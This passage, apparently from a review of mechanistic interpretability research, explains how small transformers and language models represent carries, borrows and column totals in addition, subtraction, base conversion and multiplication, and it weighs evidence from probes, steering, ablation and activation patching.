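A probe also suggests an edit of its own. Its weights define a direction in activation space, with carries on one side and no carries on the other, so moving an activation along this direction might switch the carry. Researchers call this *steering*. Dalton scaled the direction to a length of 1, which gives a vector u, and calculated the average positions along it for problems without a carry, μ₀, and with one, μ₁. For a problem whose carry is c, the edit is

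h′ = h + (μ₁₋c − h·u) u

This moves the activation along u to the average position for the opposite carry and leaves its components perpendicular to u unchanged. As controls, Dalton moved each activation by the same distance along three random directions perpendicular to u.

The test used 73 additions in which flipping the chosen carry should change exactly one digit. Dalton measured how much each edit raised the log probability of the predicted new answer relative to the original one. Compared with the controls, the carry direction made a difference of 0.004 in an early post-training version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and −0.002 in the final version, neither distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence against a carry in Olmo, because each edit changed only one token at one layer and the probes were not very accurate. At the end of the prompt they averaged 71–74%, against a majority baseline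 of 57.3%.

Even a perfect probe may give a poor direction for steering. Suppose one number in an activation is the carry plus noise, and a second number is the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers the carry exactly. Steering along the probe's weights raises the first number and lowers the second, though the carry never affects the second. Later layers may use the second number for something else. The difference between the average activations with and without a carry points along the first number only.

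Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models, using truthfulness and sentiment. They built a series of directions ranging from a probe adjusted for such correlations to the plain difference between averages, and compared them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers improves steering substantially and hardly worsens detection. Steering with a probe may therefore fail because the direction was badly chosen. When steering succeeds, the direction influences the output, but the network may not normally use it that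 way.

### Activations the network would never produce

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r, and two of them are at (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the circle. The paper reports that several common intervention methods produce such unnatural states. Some are harmless because the unusual part does not affect later layers. Others may activate a pathway that is inactive on real inputs, and the network can then give the answer the experimenter predicted for a reason unrelated to how it normally works.

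Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added pathways to four language models and confirmed that these did nothing on any of the test prompts. Some interventions still produced the expected answer through them. Measuring how far the edited activation lay from natural ones did not reliably detect these false successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. An unmodified Qwen model showed more suspect cases, in a test that deliberately excluded the part of the activation most likely to matter. Checking the range of each neuron can miss pathways in which only the combination of neuron values is abnormal.

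Swapping a complete activation between matched problems reduces this risk, since the network itself produced the inserted vector. But the rest of the run still belongs to another problem and may conflict with that vector. In 341 + 232, an inserted carry of 1 contradicts the units digits, 1 and 2, which are still available at their own positions.

### The digit of a number in another base

Darade and Thorat applied these tests to a task with an exact formula. Their transformers receive a number N, a base B and a position D, counted from the right starting at 0. They must report the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

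⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, the power is 7² = 49. The quotient 500 / 49 is about 10.2, which rounds down to 10, and 10 mod 7 = 3. In base 7, 500 is 1313, and the digit at position 2 is indeed 3. The formula's three labelled intermediate quantities are the power, the quotient and the rounded quotient.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting weights, using numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They then tested the networks on number-base pairs that were absent from training. Average accuracy was 99.83%, and two of the three networks made no mistakes.

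They then trained linear regression probes at every layer and token position. For comparison, they tried to predict each quantity directly from N, B and D by linear regression.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² from activations | R² from N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
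| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities peak in the order of the formula. From these results alone, one could reasonably infer that the network computes the quotient at the token for D and sends it to the output, where the network reduces it modulo B.

The baselines already give some reason for doubt. The raw inputs are easy to beat, because no weighted sum of three whole numbers comes close to N / B^D. The untrained networks are a harder comparison, since some quantities were nearly as decodable from them as from the trained ones. At the token for D, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score for the power, but at most 33% for the quotients. Even for the power, a high score doesn't establish that the network computed it. The probe data contained at most ten bases, which allow fewer than 60 combinations of B and D, so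 a probe with 384 weights might score well by recognising the combination.

The first causal test was an ablation in which Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from attending to the token for D, in more and more layers, and left all other attention unchanged.

| Layers with attention to D blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| All ten | 32.06% |
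| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

The ablation has the largest effect at layer 1. Attention in that layer reads the activation at D after layer 0, but the probes for the quotients don't peak until layer 2. This is some evidence against the idea that the output depends on a finished quotient, but it's not conclusive, since the quotients were already highly decodable at layer 0. The ablation shows at which layers the output depends on the token for D, but not what information it uses from that position.

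To find that out, Darade and Thorat patched the keys and values that the output positions read from D. They began with layer 1 alone, using pairs of problems that shared N and B but differed in D. In 67.63% of cases, the network gave the answer to the source problem, which supplied the activations (they call it the "donor"). It kept the target's answer in 25.11% of cases, so this layer carries much of the relevant information but not all of it.

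The decisive test patched the route at every layer and varied one input at a time. If the output reads the rounded quotient from D, patching from a source with inputs 800, 7 and 2 into a target with inputs 500, 7 and 2 should replace ⌊500 / 49⌋ = 10 with ⌊800 / 49⌋ = 16. The answer should then change from 10 mod 7 = 3 to 16 mod 7 = 2. A source that differs only in B should also change the answer, because both the power and the quotient depend on the base.

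When the source differed from the target only in N, or only in B, the networks always kept the target's answer. When it differed only in D, they never kept the target's answer, and gave the source's in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore get information through this route about which digit to report, but nothing detectable about the number or the base. The route does not carry the power either, although the probe had decoded it perfectly.

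Darade and Thorat searched for the other routes by working backwards from the output, keeping an attention link only if blocking it clearly reduced accuracy. They kept about 20% of the candidate links, counted layer by layer, and the networks still reached 93.40% accuracy with the rest blocked. In the remaining circuit, the digits of N, the digits of B, and D each reach the output through a separate set of links. These sets meet only at the output positions, where the first answer digit also feeds into the second. Of the 18 connections between positions found in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

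### What a decodable but unused quantity leaves open

The patching result is very clear, but it covers only the route from D to the output. Darade and Thorat do not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D. Those positions receive everything they need to compute a power, divide and take a remainder, so the network may follow the formula there. The retained circuit may not be the only one that works, and its lower accuracy means the full network gets some benefit from the removed links. A five-layer version behaved the same way, but it was also a small transformer trained only on this task.

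Why the quotient can be decoded at D remains uncertain. The mixing that occurs even in untrained layers must explain part of it. Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient could also be partly a by-product of a calculation that matters at the output positions. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that help the output positions combine the three inputs will also act on whatever is present at D.

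Activations can also affect a network's answer when a probe reads the quantity from them poorly. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the object tokens influenced the answer in middle layers, where a probe could decode the count only weakly. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the same tokens, but patching them had no effect. Researchers who run causal tests only where a probe succeeds may therefore miss activations that affect the answer.

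Still, there are good reasons to start with probes. Darade and Thorat's networks have ten layers and eleven relevant token positions, which gives 110 places to patch for each pair of problems. A large language model that writes out its reasoning has many thousands. Probes can cover all of them using activations saved from ordinary runs, whereas every patch needs a new run. Probes also provide a specific hypothesis to test causally. Darade and Thorat varied N and B separately because the probes had suggested a quotient at D, and a quotient depends on both. Without that hypothesis, they might have stopped after the layer-1 patch, which varied only D. Its results would have looked the same whether the route carried the quotient or just the position.

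## How do small networks trained on addition handle carries?

A network trained only on addition may have just one or two layers and a few attention heads. Researchers can therefore examine it much more thoroughly than a large language model, disabling or swapping each part in turn and using the labels to work out what that part contributes.

### Five subtasks and three heads

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. It outputs the leading digit of the answer first. Training used about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, too few for the model to succeed by memorizing answers.

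To interpret the network, they divided addition into labelled subtasks. Three of these need only the two digits in one column:

- *Base Add*: the last digit of the column sum, (aₖ + bₖ) mod 10
- *Make Carry*: whether the column sum is 10 or more
- *Make Sum 9*: whether the column sum is exactly 9

The other two connect columns. *Use Carry* adds 1 to a column when the column to its right produces a carry, and *Use Sum 9* passes a carry through a column that sums to 9.

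During training, the error on each answer digit fell along its own curve, which suggested that the network handles the digits separately. Within a column, problems that needed a carry improved later than problems that needed only Base Add. To test whether the digits are handled separately, Quirke and Barez disabled all three heads at one token position at a time. Disabling them at the position of the first answer digit, where the network predicts the second, produced 110 wrong answers in the sample they list. In 97 of these, only the second digit was wrong.

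The attention patterns show which columns each stream uses. When the network predicts the thousands digit, one head reads the thousands column, another the hundreds and the third the tens. At the next position all three move one column to the right. Quirke and Barez matched the heads to subtasks as follows:

| Column read | Subtask | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Base Add | 10 |
| Hundreds | Make Carry and Make Sum 9 | 3 |
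| Tens | Make Carry | 2 |

Ablation supports the first row. Replacing the output of the Base Add head with its average raised the loss on problems without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. For the last step, Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP stores the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations of results, but they say they have not tested this.

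### A carry from outside the window

Three columns are not always enough. Under this scheme, column k receives a carry in two cases:

- the column to its right sums to 10 or more, or
- that column sums to 9 and the next one to the right sums to 10 or more.

In 77778 + 22222, the units sum to 10 and every other column sums to 9. The rule gives the correct 0 for the units, tens and hundreds. For the thousands digit it looks at the hundreds and tens, finds two 9s and no carry, and leaves the digit at 9. The ten-thousands digit also stays at 9, so the result is 99000 instead of 100000. (The real network might get one of the leading digits right, because it uses extra attention there in a way that Quirke and Barez did not work out.)

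They predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed that the network does badly on such cascades. The rule also implies how often it should fail. It goes wrong whenever a column that makes a carry is followed on its left by two columns that sum to 9. With random digits the first has a probability of 45% and each of the others 10%, and in a five-digit problem the pattern can start in three places:

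3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%

Researchers later rebuilt the one-layer model, and it failed on 12,621 of a million additions, or 1.26%. This rate agrees well with the three-column account if the test problems were random, and the agreement supports that account more strongly than the attention patterns do.

The later researchers found that including cascades in the training data sped up learning but did not lower the final loss. Adding a fourth or fifth head did not lower it either. The smallest network that did much better had two layers of three heads. In a single layer, heads can read only the original digits and the answer digits the network has already written, so they cannot move the MLP's results from one position to another. A second layer makes this possible because its heads can read what the first layer's MLP computed.

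### Adding digits, placing carries and applying them

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied a different type of two-layer network, the *encoder*, in which every position can attend to every other, including later ones. These networks read two three-digit numbers and produce the three answer digits at once, at three "=" signs. All six training runs reached perfect accuracy.

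The first layer of these networks combines the two digits of each column. Kruthoff plotted this layer's output along the directions in which it varied most. The problems were grouped by whether the column sum was below 10, and sums of 9 formed a separate group. After attention in the second layer, they were grouped instead by whether a column needed an incoming carry.

Ablation identified a more specific role for each part of the second layer. With the last MLP removed, the tens digit was still right in 95% of problems without carries. When the units column produced a carry, the tens digit was right in 10% of problems or fewer, and nearly all the errors were exactly one too low because the network had added the digits but left out the carry. Removing one of the two attention heads, which Kruthoff calls the "decision head", had the opposite effect. Every digit that needed a carry still got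 one, but so did many that didn't. In problems without carries, the tens digit was one too high 69% of the time. These figures average over runs that differed widely. The decision head seems mainly to prevent unneeded carries.

To find the neurons responsible for carrying, Kruthoff compared activations on problems with and without carries and selected the neurons that were more active when there was a carry. Disabling about 86 of them, two thirds of the 128 neurons in that MLP, made every digit that needed a carry come out one too low and left the other digits unchanged. In a wider network with 1,024 neurons, the same method selected about 650, so it did not pick out a small group of specialised carry neurons in either network.

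Which layer performed each step also varied. In one run with less training data, the first layer already moved information about the neighbouring column. In three-layer networks, Kruthoff found no single head that placed the carries. Even the networks that added three-digit numbers perfectly did not learn a general procedure. Similar networks, trained on three-digit numbers but with room for six digits, got only 10–15% of six-digit additions right. Including 100 six-digit examples in the training data brought accuracy close to 100%.

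Kruthoff then gave 1,000 four-digit additions to three language models with 7 billion parameters each. In each model, some heads linked digits of the same column, as in the small networks. Disabling two of these heads cut accuracy from 87% to 30% in Llemma, from 85% to about 34% in Zephyr and from 33% to 17% in Alpaca. This shows that the models need those heads for addition, but not that the heads handle carries. The main evidence about carries is that activations in later layers of Llemma grouped problems by whether a carry was needed. Kruthoff calls the evidence from these models "suggestive", which seems right for this grouping because the layers that follow might not use it, just as they might not use information that a probe detects.

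### Carries that depend on several columns

Neither study explained how a network that writes from left to right could handle a long cascade. Researchers have since trained 46 small transformers, most with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Sixteen of them add, seven subtract and 23 do both. They made rare cases more common in 60% of the training problems, for instance by changing digits so that more columns summed to 9. Twenty-nine of the models exceeded 99.99% accuracy on problems of up to 13 digits. Several of the two-layer addition models made no mistakes in a million problems.

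The method the researchers derived from these networks distinguishes two kinds of carry. One, the *per-digit carry*, depends only on a single column. It is 1 if the column's digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and "uncertain" if they sum to 9.

The *resolved carry* is a column's outgoing carry in the written method. If the column's per-digit carry is uncertain, the resolved carry equals that of the column to the right. Otherwise, it equals the per-digit carry.

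Quirke and Barez's network can resolve an uncertain column only by looking at the column next to it, but the new rule can be repeated across any number of columns. A network can also start adding before it has seen the units, by recording which columns are uncertain and resolving them later, which suits a transformer that reads and writes from left to right.

The researchers' worked example for a five-digit network gives these steps, here applied to 77778 + 22222:

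| Token just read | Step | Digit written next |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit of 22222 | Hundreds sum to 9: uncertain | |
| Tens digit of 22222 | Tens sum to 9: uncertain | |
| Units digit of 22222 | Units sum to 10, so the tens pass on a carry | |
| "=" | The hundreds, thousands and ten-thousands are all uncertain, so each passes the carry on | 1 |
| 1 | Ten-thousands: 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| 0 | Thousands: 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
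| 0 | Hundreds: 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| 0 | Tens: 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| 0 | Units: 8 + 2 = 10 | 0 |

Patching showed that when the network predicts the hundreds digit, it works out the per-digit carry from the tens digits again, even though it has already resolved the carry at the end of the second number. It uses the stored value only when the two disagree. The researchers connect this with the order of learning. The single-column estimate, which is right about 90% of the time, appeared early in training, and the network added a correction later.

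A program that followed the proposed steps solved a million additions without error, which shows that the method is correct but not that the network uses it.

### Swapping the resolved carry

Earlier work had left open whether a network computes a carry that depends on several columns. To test whether networks use the method, the researchers patched activations in four of them. Two add numbers of six or eight digits, and two of the same sizes also subtract. Swapping the relevant activations between problems changed the answer as expected under the method. The researchers then used path patching to trace the resolved carry through several heads to the MLP that produces the answer digit. Comparisons with matched controls showed that the effects were specific to the carry.

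That MLP treats the carry as an on-off signal. When the researchers gradually moved its input from "no carry" to "carry", the output jumped from one digit to the next. They found the same jump in models that add 5-, 6-, 8-, 10- and 13-digit numbers.

In most cases no single head or MLP was necessary, because several heads delivered the same carry. Disabling one of them had little effect, but disabling all the parts that performed the same subtask caused errors. This redundancy increased with the number of digits.

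The timing also varied. Linear probes found the resolved carry in the second layer at the positions where the network produces the answer, with a lag of two tokens in models for five and six digits and three tokens in models for eight. Patching indicated that the "=" position stores the carry but that the carry originates elsewhere. The worked example, in which everything is settled by "=", therefore shows the order of steps in one network, not the timing in all of them.

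Probe results on when a network computes a carry have another weakness, because a linear probe can compute the carry itself from stored digits. In models for 10 to 13 digits, the activations for "carry" and "no carry" also lay closer together, and the researchers could not find where the carry came from. They suggest that these networks compress a *place-value code*, a running amount in which columns further right count for less. A probe can compute a carry using a weighted sum of the same form.

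### Borrowing in subtraction

Subtraction has the same structure with different labels. A column needs a borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, and none if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the column needs a borrow only if the column to its right needs one. In 532 − 238 = 294, the units borrow from the tens. The tens digits are both 3, so the borrow turns their difference from 0 into −1, which gives a 9 and another borrow from the hundreds.

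The networks must also write the sign before any digit, so they have to compare the whole numbers first. Networks trained only on subtraction were less reliable than those trained on addition. Of two six-digit models that differed only in their random starting point, one failed on 2 problems per million and the other on 3,889.

Models trained on both addition and subtraction reused much of their addition machinery for subtraction. The researchers started one of these models from a trained addition model. It ended up using 96 attention heads and MLPs, counted separately at each token position, and 48 of them came from the addition model. Of those 48, it still used 42 for addition, 40 for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 for subtraction with a negative answer. Models trained on both operations from scratch shared parts in the same way.

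The same part of a network can serve both addition and subtraction while storing carries and borrows in different forms. In one model, the borrow directions for positive and negative answers were nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.9, but their cosine with the carry direction was only about 0.21. A probe trained on carries would probably miss the borrows in that model.

The researchers had mapped this machinery by disabling parts one at a time, and a further test showed that the map was incomplete. When they kept only the mapped parts and disrupted everything else, addition still worked, and so did the choice of operation and sign, but some subtraction digits were wrong. The missing parts were heads in the last layer that delivered the borrow. Disabling single parts had not revealed them because each was redundant on its own. Restoring about ten parts brought subtraction back to at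 least 94% accuracy, whereas restoring randomly chosen parts made little difference until there were about 80. Patching the borrow heads as a group changed the answer digit in every case, while the matched control never changed it.

The detailed causal evidence covers only the four patched models. The evidence that the other models share the same method comes from an automated search and ablation, and several of the tests used a single training run. The researchers have not shown that any one head selects the column that decides a carry, and they do not claim that large language models add this way.

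### What the subtasks predict and what they assume

The labels group problems by the carries they need, so researchers can look for failures on problems that rarely appear in a random test. In ten-digit addition, the longest cascades occur in about 3 in 10,000 random problems. With the labels, Quirke and Barez knew which problems to try before seeing the network fail on them, and the later researchers knew which ones to add to the training data.

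Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, used labels to locate a different failure. A one-layer network trained on all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 got 92% of them right, but under 0.1% once the same problems had an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056. Adding this layout to the training data helped with those problems, but not with real three-digit numbers. In the training problems, the hundreds digit of the answer is always the carry from the tens, so nothing required the network to distinguish the two, although the written method labels them separately. When the numbers had hundreds digits of their own, the network still treated the answer's hundreds digit as the carry, and scored the carry's value much higher than the correct digit. Training on examples chosen to separate the two made the correct digit score higher than the carry's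 value, while the same amount of ordinary extra data did not. Even then, fewer than 5% of complete answers were right, because other errors remained.

The choice of subtasks is also an assumption. A network could find a carry by comparing a weighted sum of the digits with a threshold, without testing whether a column sums to 9, although Quirke and Barez present their list of subtasks as what any correct algorithm must do. Their automated search could find only subtasks on the list, and it left some parts of the network unidentified. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) builds on much the same subtasks and assumes that each answer digit depends on three pairs of digits. An analysis limited to three pairs cannot describe how a network solves a longer cascade, such as the one in 77778 + 22222.

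The order in which networks learn digits is another reason for caution. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the highest digit first and the units last, although carries start in the units. This happened even when the networks wrote the units first.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by how well each digit can be predicted from the training data. The first digit of an addend helps predict the size of the total, but its units digit doesn't help predict the units digit of the answer unless the carry out of the units is known. With two numbers, for example, if one ends in 7 and there is no carry, the answer must end in 7, 8 or 9. A network that has learned something about carries from the higher digits can therefore use it to learn the lower digits, whereas the written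 method computes the lower digits first. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random one, the networks failed to learn the lower digits. Random labels might have disrupted training in general, so the researchers also tried keeping the answers correct and leaving the thousands digit out of the training objective. The error rate on each of the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

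## What does multiplication require that addition does not?

Adding two numbers involves one pair of digits per column and a carry of 0 or 1. Multiplying two four-digit numbers can require summing four products of digits in one column and carrying as much as 35 to the next. Transformers trained directly on such products often learn the first and last digits of the answer but never the middle ones. To find out why, researchers have looked for the column total and the incoming carry inside networks that succeed. In one case, they trained a network to predict such a label directly.

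### Why the middle digits depend on so much

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) divides multiplication in any base into two stages. The first is a *convolution*: multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, and add up the products that belong to the same column. The second stage passes the carries along. For 5176 × 9739 = 50409064, this gives:

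| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Incoming carry | Column total | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×9 + 6×3 | 81 | 5 | 86 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×9 + 7×3 + 6×7 | 72 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 5×9 + 1×3 + 7×7 + 6×9 | 151 | 8 | 159 | 9 |
| 4 | 5×3 + 1×7 + 7×9 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 5×7 + 1×9 | 44 | 10 | 54 | 4 |
| 6 | 5×9 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

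In multiplication, the answer digit in column 3 depends on ten digit products, four from its own column and six from the columns to its right. The digit in column 4 depends on 13. In an addition problem, a column's outgoing carry depends on its incoming carry only when the column sum is 9. In multiplication, it depends on the incoming carry in most columns. For example, the carry into column 3 can be anything from 0 to 26, so a column sum of 151 can produce an outgoing carry of 15, 16 or 17.

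The columns further right matter less and less. The carry into column 4 is

c₄ = ⌊s₃/10 + s₂/100 + s₁/1000 + s₀/10000⌋

In the example, the four terms are 15.1, 0.72, 0.081 and 0.0054, which add up to 15.9 and give a carry of 15. A network could estimate this carry to within 3 from the neighbouring column alone, but an exact answer often requires more columns. The carry into column 3 is ⌊7.2 + 0.81 + 0.054⌋ = 8. Column 2 alone gives 7, so a network that used only this estimate would write 8 in column 3 instead of 9.

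A network working from the right no longer needs the earlier products once it has the column total. After reaching the total of 159 in column 3, it can write the 9, carry the 15 and discard all ten products so far. For column 4 it needs only the 15 and three new products.

*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the subtask analysis from the addition studies to a one-layer transformer. With a one-digit multiplier, the network learned digit products first, then carries, and finally the cases in which a column both receives a carry and passes one on. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, it got the units digit right every time and the leading digit right in 91% of cases, but its accuracy on the middle digits was about 10%, no better than guessing.

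Adding up the products seems to be harder than forming them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a very small network to write out its steps. The network solved no multi-digit multiplications. For 983 × 43 it correctly wrote products such as 900 × 40 = 36000, but in such problems it mostly failed on the final line, where it had to add as many as nine terms at once. Digit order affects the difficulty of this last step. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, a one-layer network that first wrote out the product for each digit of the multiplier reached 80.2% accuracy with answers in the usual order and 99.6% with the units digit first.

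### Training with steps that disappear

Bai and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, two layers of four attention heads each, on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, written with the units first. They trained one on only problems and answers, and the other by *implicit chain of thought*, an existing method in which the training examples at first include written steps. For 12 × 34, these steps are the row products 48 and 360 and their running sum, 408. After each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained.

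The second network solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps. The first solved about 1%, although it got about 81% of individual digits right. Training the first network for 60 passes instead of 13 did not help, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. The smallest architecture in which the gradual method worked had two layers of four heads.

Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on every answer digit to see which inputs each network used. The middle answer digits in the successful network responded to the input digits they should depend on, but some of these dependencies were missing in the other network.

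They then trained linear regression probes to predict the column total at each position where a network predicts an answer digit. The probes read the second layer after attention and before the MLP. For columns 2 to 6, the probes' errors were much smaller in the successful network. The written steps contained row products and their running sums, so the network was not simply given the column totals it came to encode.

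The failed network is a useful control because it received the same digits. But a linear probe can estimate a column sum fairly well from stored digits alone, and the comparison does not show how much this contributes to the probe's score on the successful network. Bai and colleagues did not swap column sums between problems to test whether the network uses them.

### Storing and retrieving digit products

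The attention patterns suggest how the successful network collects the products it needs. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores the result at the position it attends from. In the second layer, heads at the answer positions read from the positions that hold the pairs they need. Bai and colleagues describe this structure as a tree, with digits at the bottom, stored pairs in the middle and the answer digit at the top.

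For the hundreds digit of the answer, the network needs three products from column 2 and the carry from columns 0 and 1. With the digits of the two numbers written a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, it finds them here:

| Position | Pairs that first-layer heads read there | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | column sum |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ | column sum |
| First answer digit | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ | incoming carry |

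The units product, a₀b₀, also affects the carry, but Bai and colleagues could not determine where the network gets it. These patterns, averaged over 1,000 test problems, show which digits reach which position, but Bai and colleagues did not test the individual links by intervening on them.

A head that reads two digits does not multiply them. It adds their vectors in fixed proportions, α and 1 − α:

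output = α × A(a) + (1 − α) × B(b)

A(a) and B(b) are the vectors the head produces for the two digits. The set of all sums A(a) + B(b) is called a *Minkowski sum*. With ten possible digits on each side, it contains up to 100 points in ten clusters of ten, and each cluster has the same shape as the arrangement of the clusters. A point can identify the pair of digits, and the MLP that follows can turn it into a product. If the head weights both digits equally and position plays no role, 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 give the same point, which is harmless because their products are equal.

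Bai and colleagues found that the answer digits in the successful network's last layer lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Each digit is directly opposite the one that differs from it by 5. Waves that repeat every ten, five and two digits produce this shape, and similar representations occur in pretrained models. The network that failed to learn multiplication showed no obvious pattern.

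With a constant term, these waves explained 99% of the variation across the ten digits in the last layer (the median R²) and 84% in the embeddings. Fitting the same six terms to ten random numbers would give an average R² of about 0.56, so the last-layer result is much stronger. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit after adding two more frequencies, but this was guaranteed because ten wave terms can reproduce any ten numbers.

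### From a label to a training signal

Bai and colleagues also tracked how the failed network learned each digit. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, and the hundreds digit later. Once these were right, almost all the training signal came from the four remaining digits, in columns 3 to 6, but the error on them stopped falling. The 12-layer network showed the same pattern.

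They then used the column total as an additional training target. They attached a linear regression to each of two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the total tₖ at the position where the network predicts answer digit k. The quantity to minimise became

L = L_answer + λ × average of (t̂ₖ − tₖ)²

where L_answer is the ordinary error on the answer, t̂ₖ is the prediction, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The average runs over the eight columns and the two heads. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% without any written steps. Its attention formed a similar tree, and one second-layer head also read all the digits needed for each answer digit at once.

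The result shows that two layers are enough to represent a working method, so the ordinary network must have failed to find one during training. Bai and colleagues think this happened because ordinary training does not lead a transformer to learn long-range dependencies.

I am less sure that distance is the problem, because the question and answer together take up only about two dozen tokens, and attention can reach any earlier token in a single step. The extra loss also reflects partial progress, which the loss on the answer digit mostly does not. If the correct total is 159, the regression loss is much lower for an estimate of 150 than for one of 60. But both estimates end in 0, and the correct answer digit is 9, so a network trained only on answers gains little from a better estimate until it is within a few units of the total. Training on other labels, such as the column sum without the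 carry, would help to separate these explanations.

If a network learns the column total only because the extra loss trains it to, finding the total with a probe no longer reveals how the network would multiply on its own. The evidence that the total is useful is the higher accuracy on the answers.

Networks can also learn long products without this label. Qiu and colleagues had reached 99.9% accuracy on five-digit numbers by using more layers, writing answers with the units first and training on a larger share of easy problems. With only the first two changes, accuracy was 8.7%.

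Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 300,000 products of numbers with different lengths, so that many problems were short. They varied how they wrote the numbers:

| Format | Accuracy on 4×4-digit products |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% |
| Units of the answer first | 28% |
| Zeros added to make all numbers equally long | 73% |
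| Both changes | 100% |

The same two changes let Shen and colleagues' network multiply numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly. Bai and colleagues' ordinary network also wrote the units first, and its numbers all had four digits, so the format cannot explain why their 12-layer version failed. The main differences are that Bai and colleagues' network was trained only on four-digit problems and processed at most about 5 million examples, counting repeats, while Shen and colleagues' network processed about 90 million. The low accuracy of ordinary training may therefore depend heavily on which examples are used and how long training lasts.

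### A separate position for each carry

Satariyan and colleagues changed only the spacing of the digits. Their transformers have six layers with four heads each and write the leading digit first, with both numbers padded to four digits and answers to eight. With a space token between digits, three training runs reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy. Without spaces, accuracy was 1%.

The comparison has only one run without spaces, but the gap between it and the spaced runs is far larger than the differences among the spaced runs. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help because they provide positions not used for anything else. The spaces also give the network more positions at which to compute, and may make the digits easier to align. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose putting spaces only in the answer or only in the input numbers, and trying other filler tokens.

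The spaced networks learned the outermost digits first and those in columns 3 and 4 last. The leading digit depends on all 16 digit products, but the leading digits of the two numbers usually nearly determine it. For 5176 × 9739, the estimate 5.2 × 9.7 is about 50, which gives the correct leading digit, 5.

To look for the carry, Satariyan and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations at the spaces before the answer digits. PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, and it needs no labels. The activations for each column formed a ring or part of one. The researchers then used a related method, the diffusion map, to plot the activations for column 3 after the fourth layer, and coloured each point by its incoming carry. The carries ran in order around the ring from 0 to 30. After the last layer, the points were grouped by answer digit instead.

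The points covered only a short arc for problems without carries and nearly closed the ring for problems with seven carries. This difference reflects how many different carry values occur in each group and does not mean that the code changes. The plots come from one of the three trained networks.

### Swapping carries between matched products

A network could contain a ring ordered by carry without using it, so Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching between problems with the same column sum. Suppose the sum is 151 in both problems, and the carry is 10 in the target and 5 in the source. The target's total is 161, so its digit is 1. If the patch transfers the carry, the total becomes 156 and the digit changes to 6.

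For column 3, the researchers patched the space before the answer digit after one layer at a time:

| Patched after | Digit changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Third layer | 46% |
| Fourth layer | 67% |
| Fifth layer | 84% |

After the first two layers, patching any single position had an effect of at most 11%. The activation in the last layer directly determines the digit, so patching it necessarily transfers the source's answer. The result for that layer is therefore not evidence about carries.

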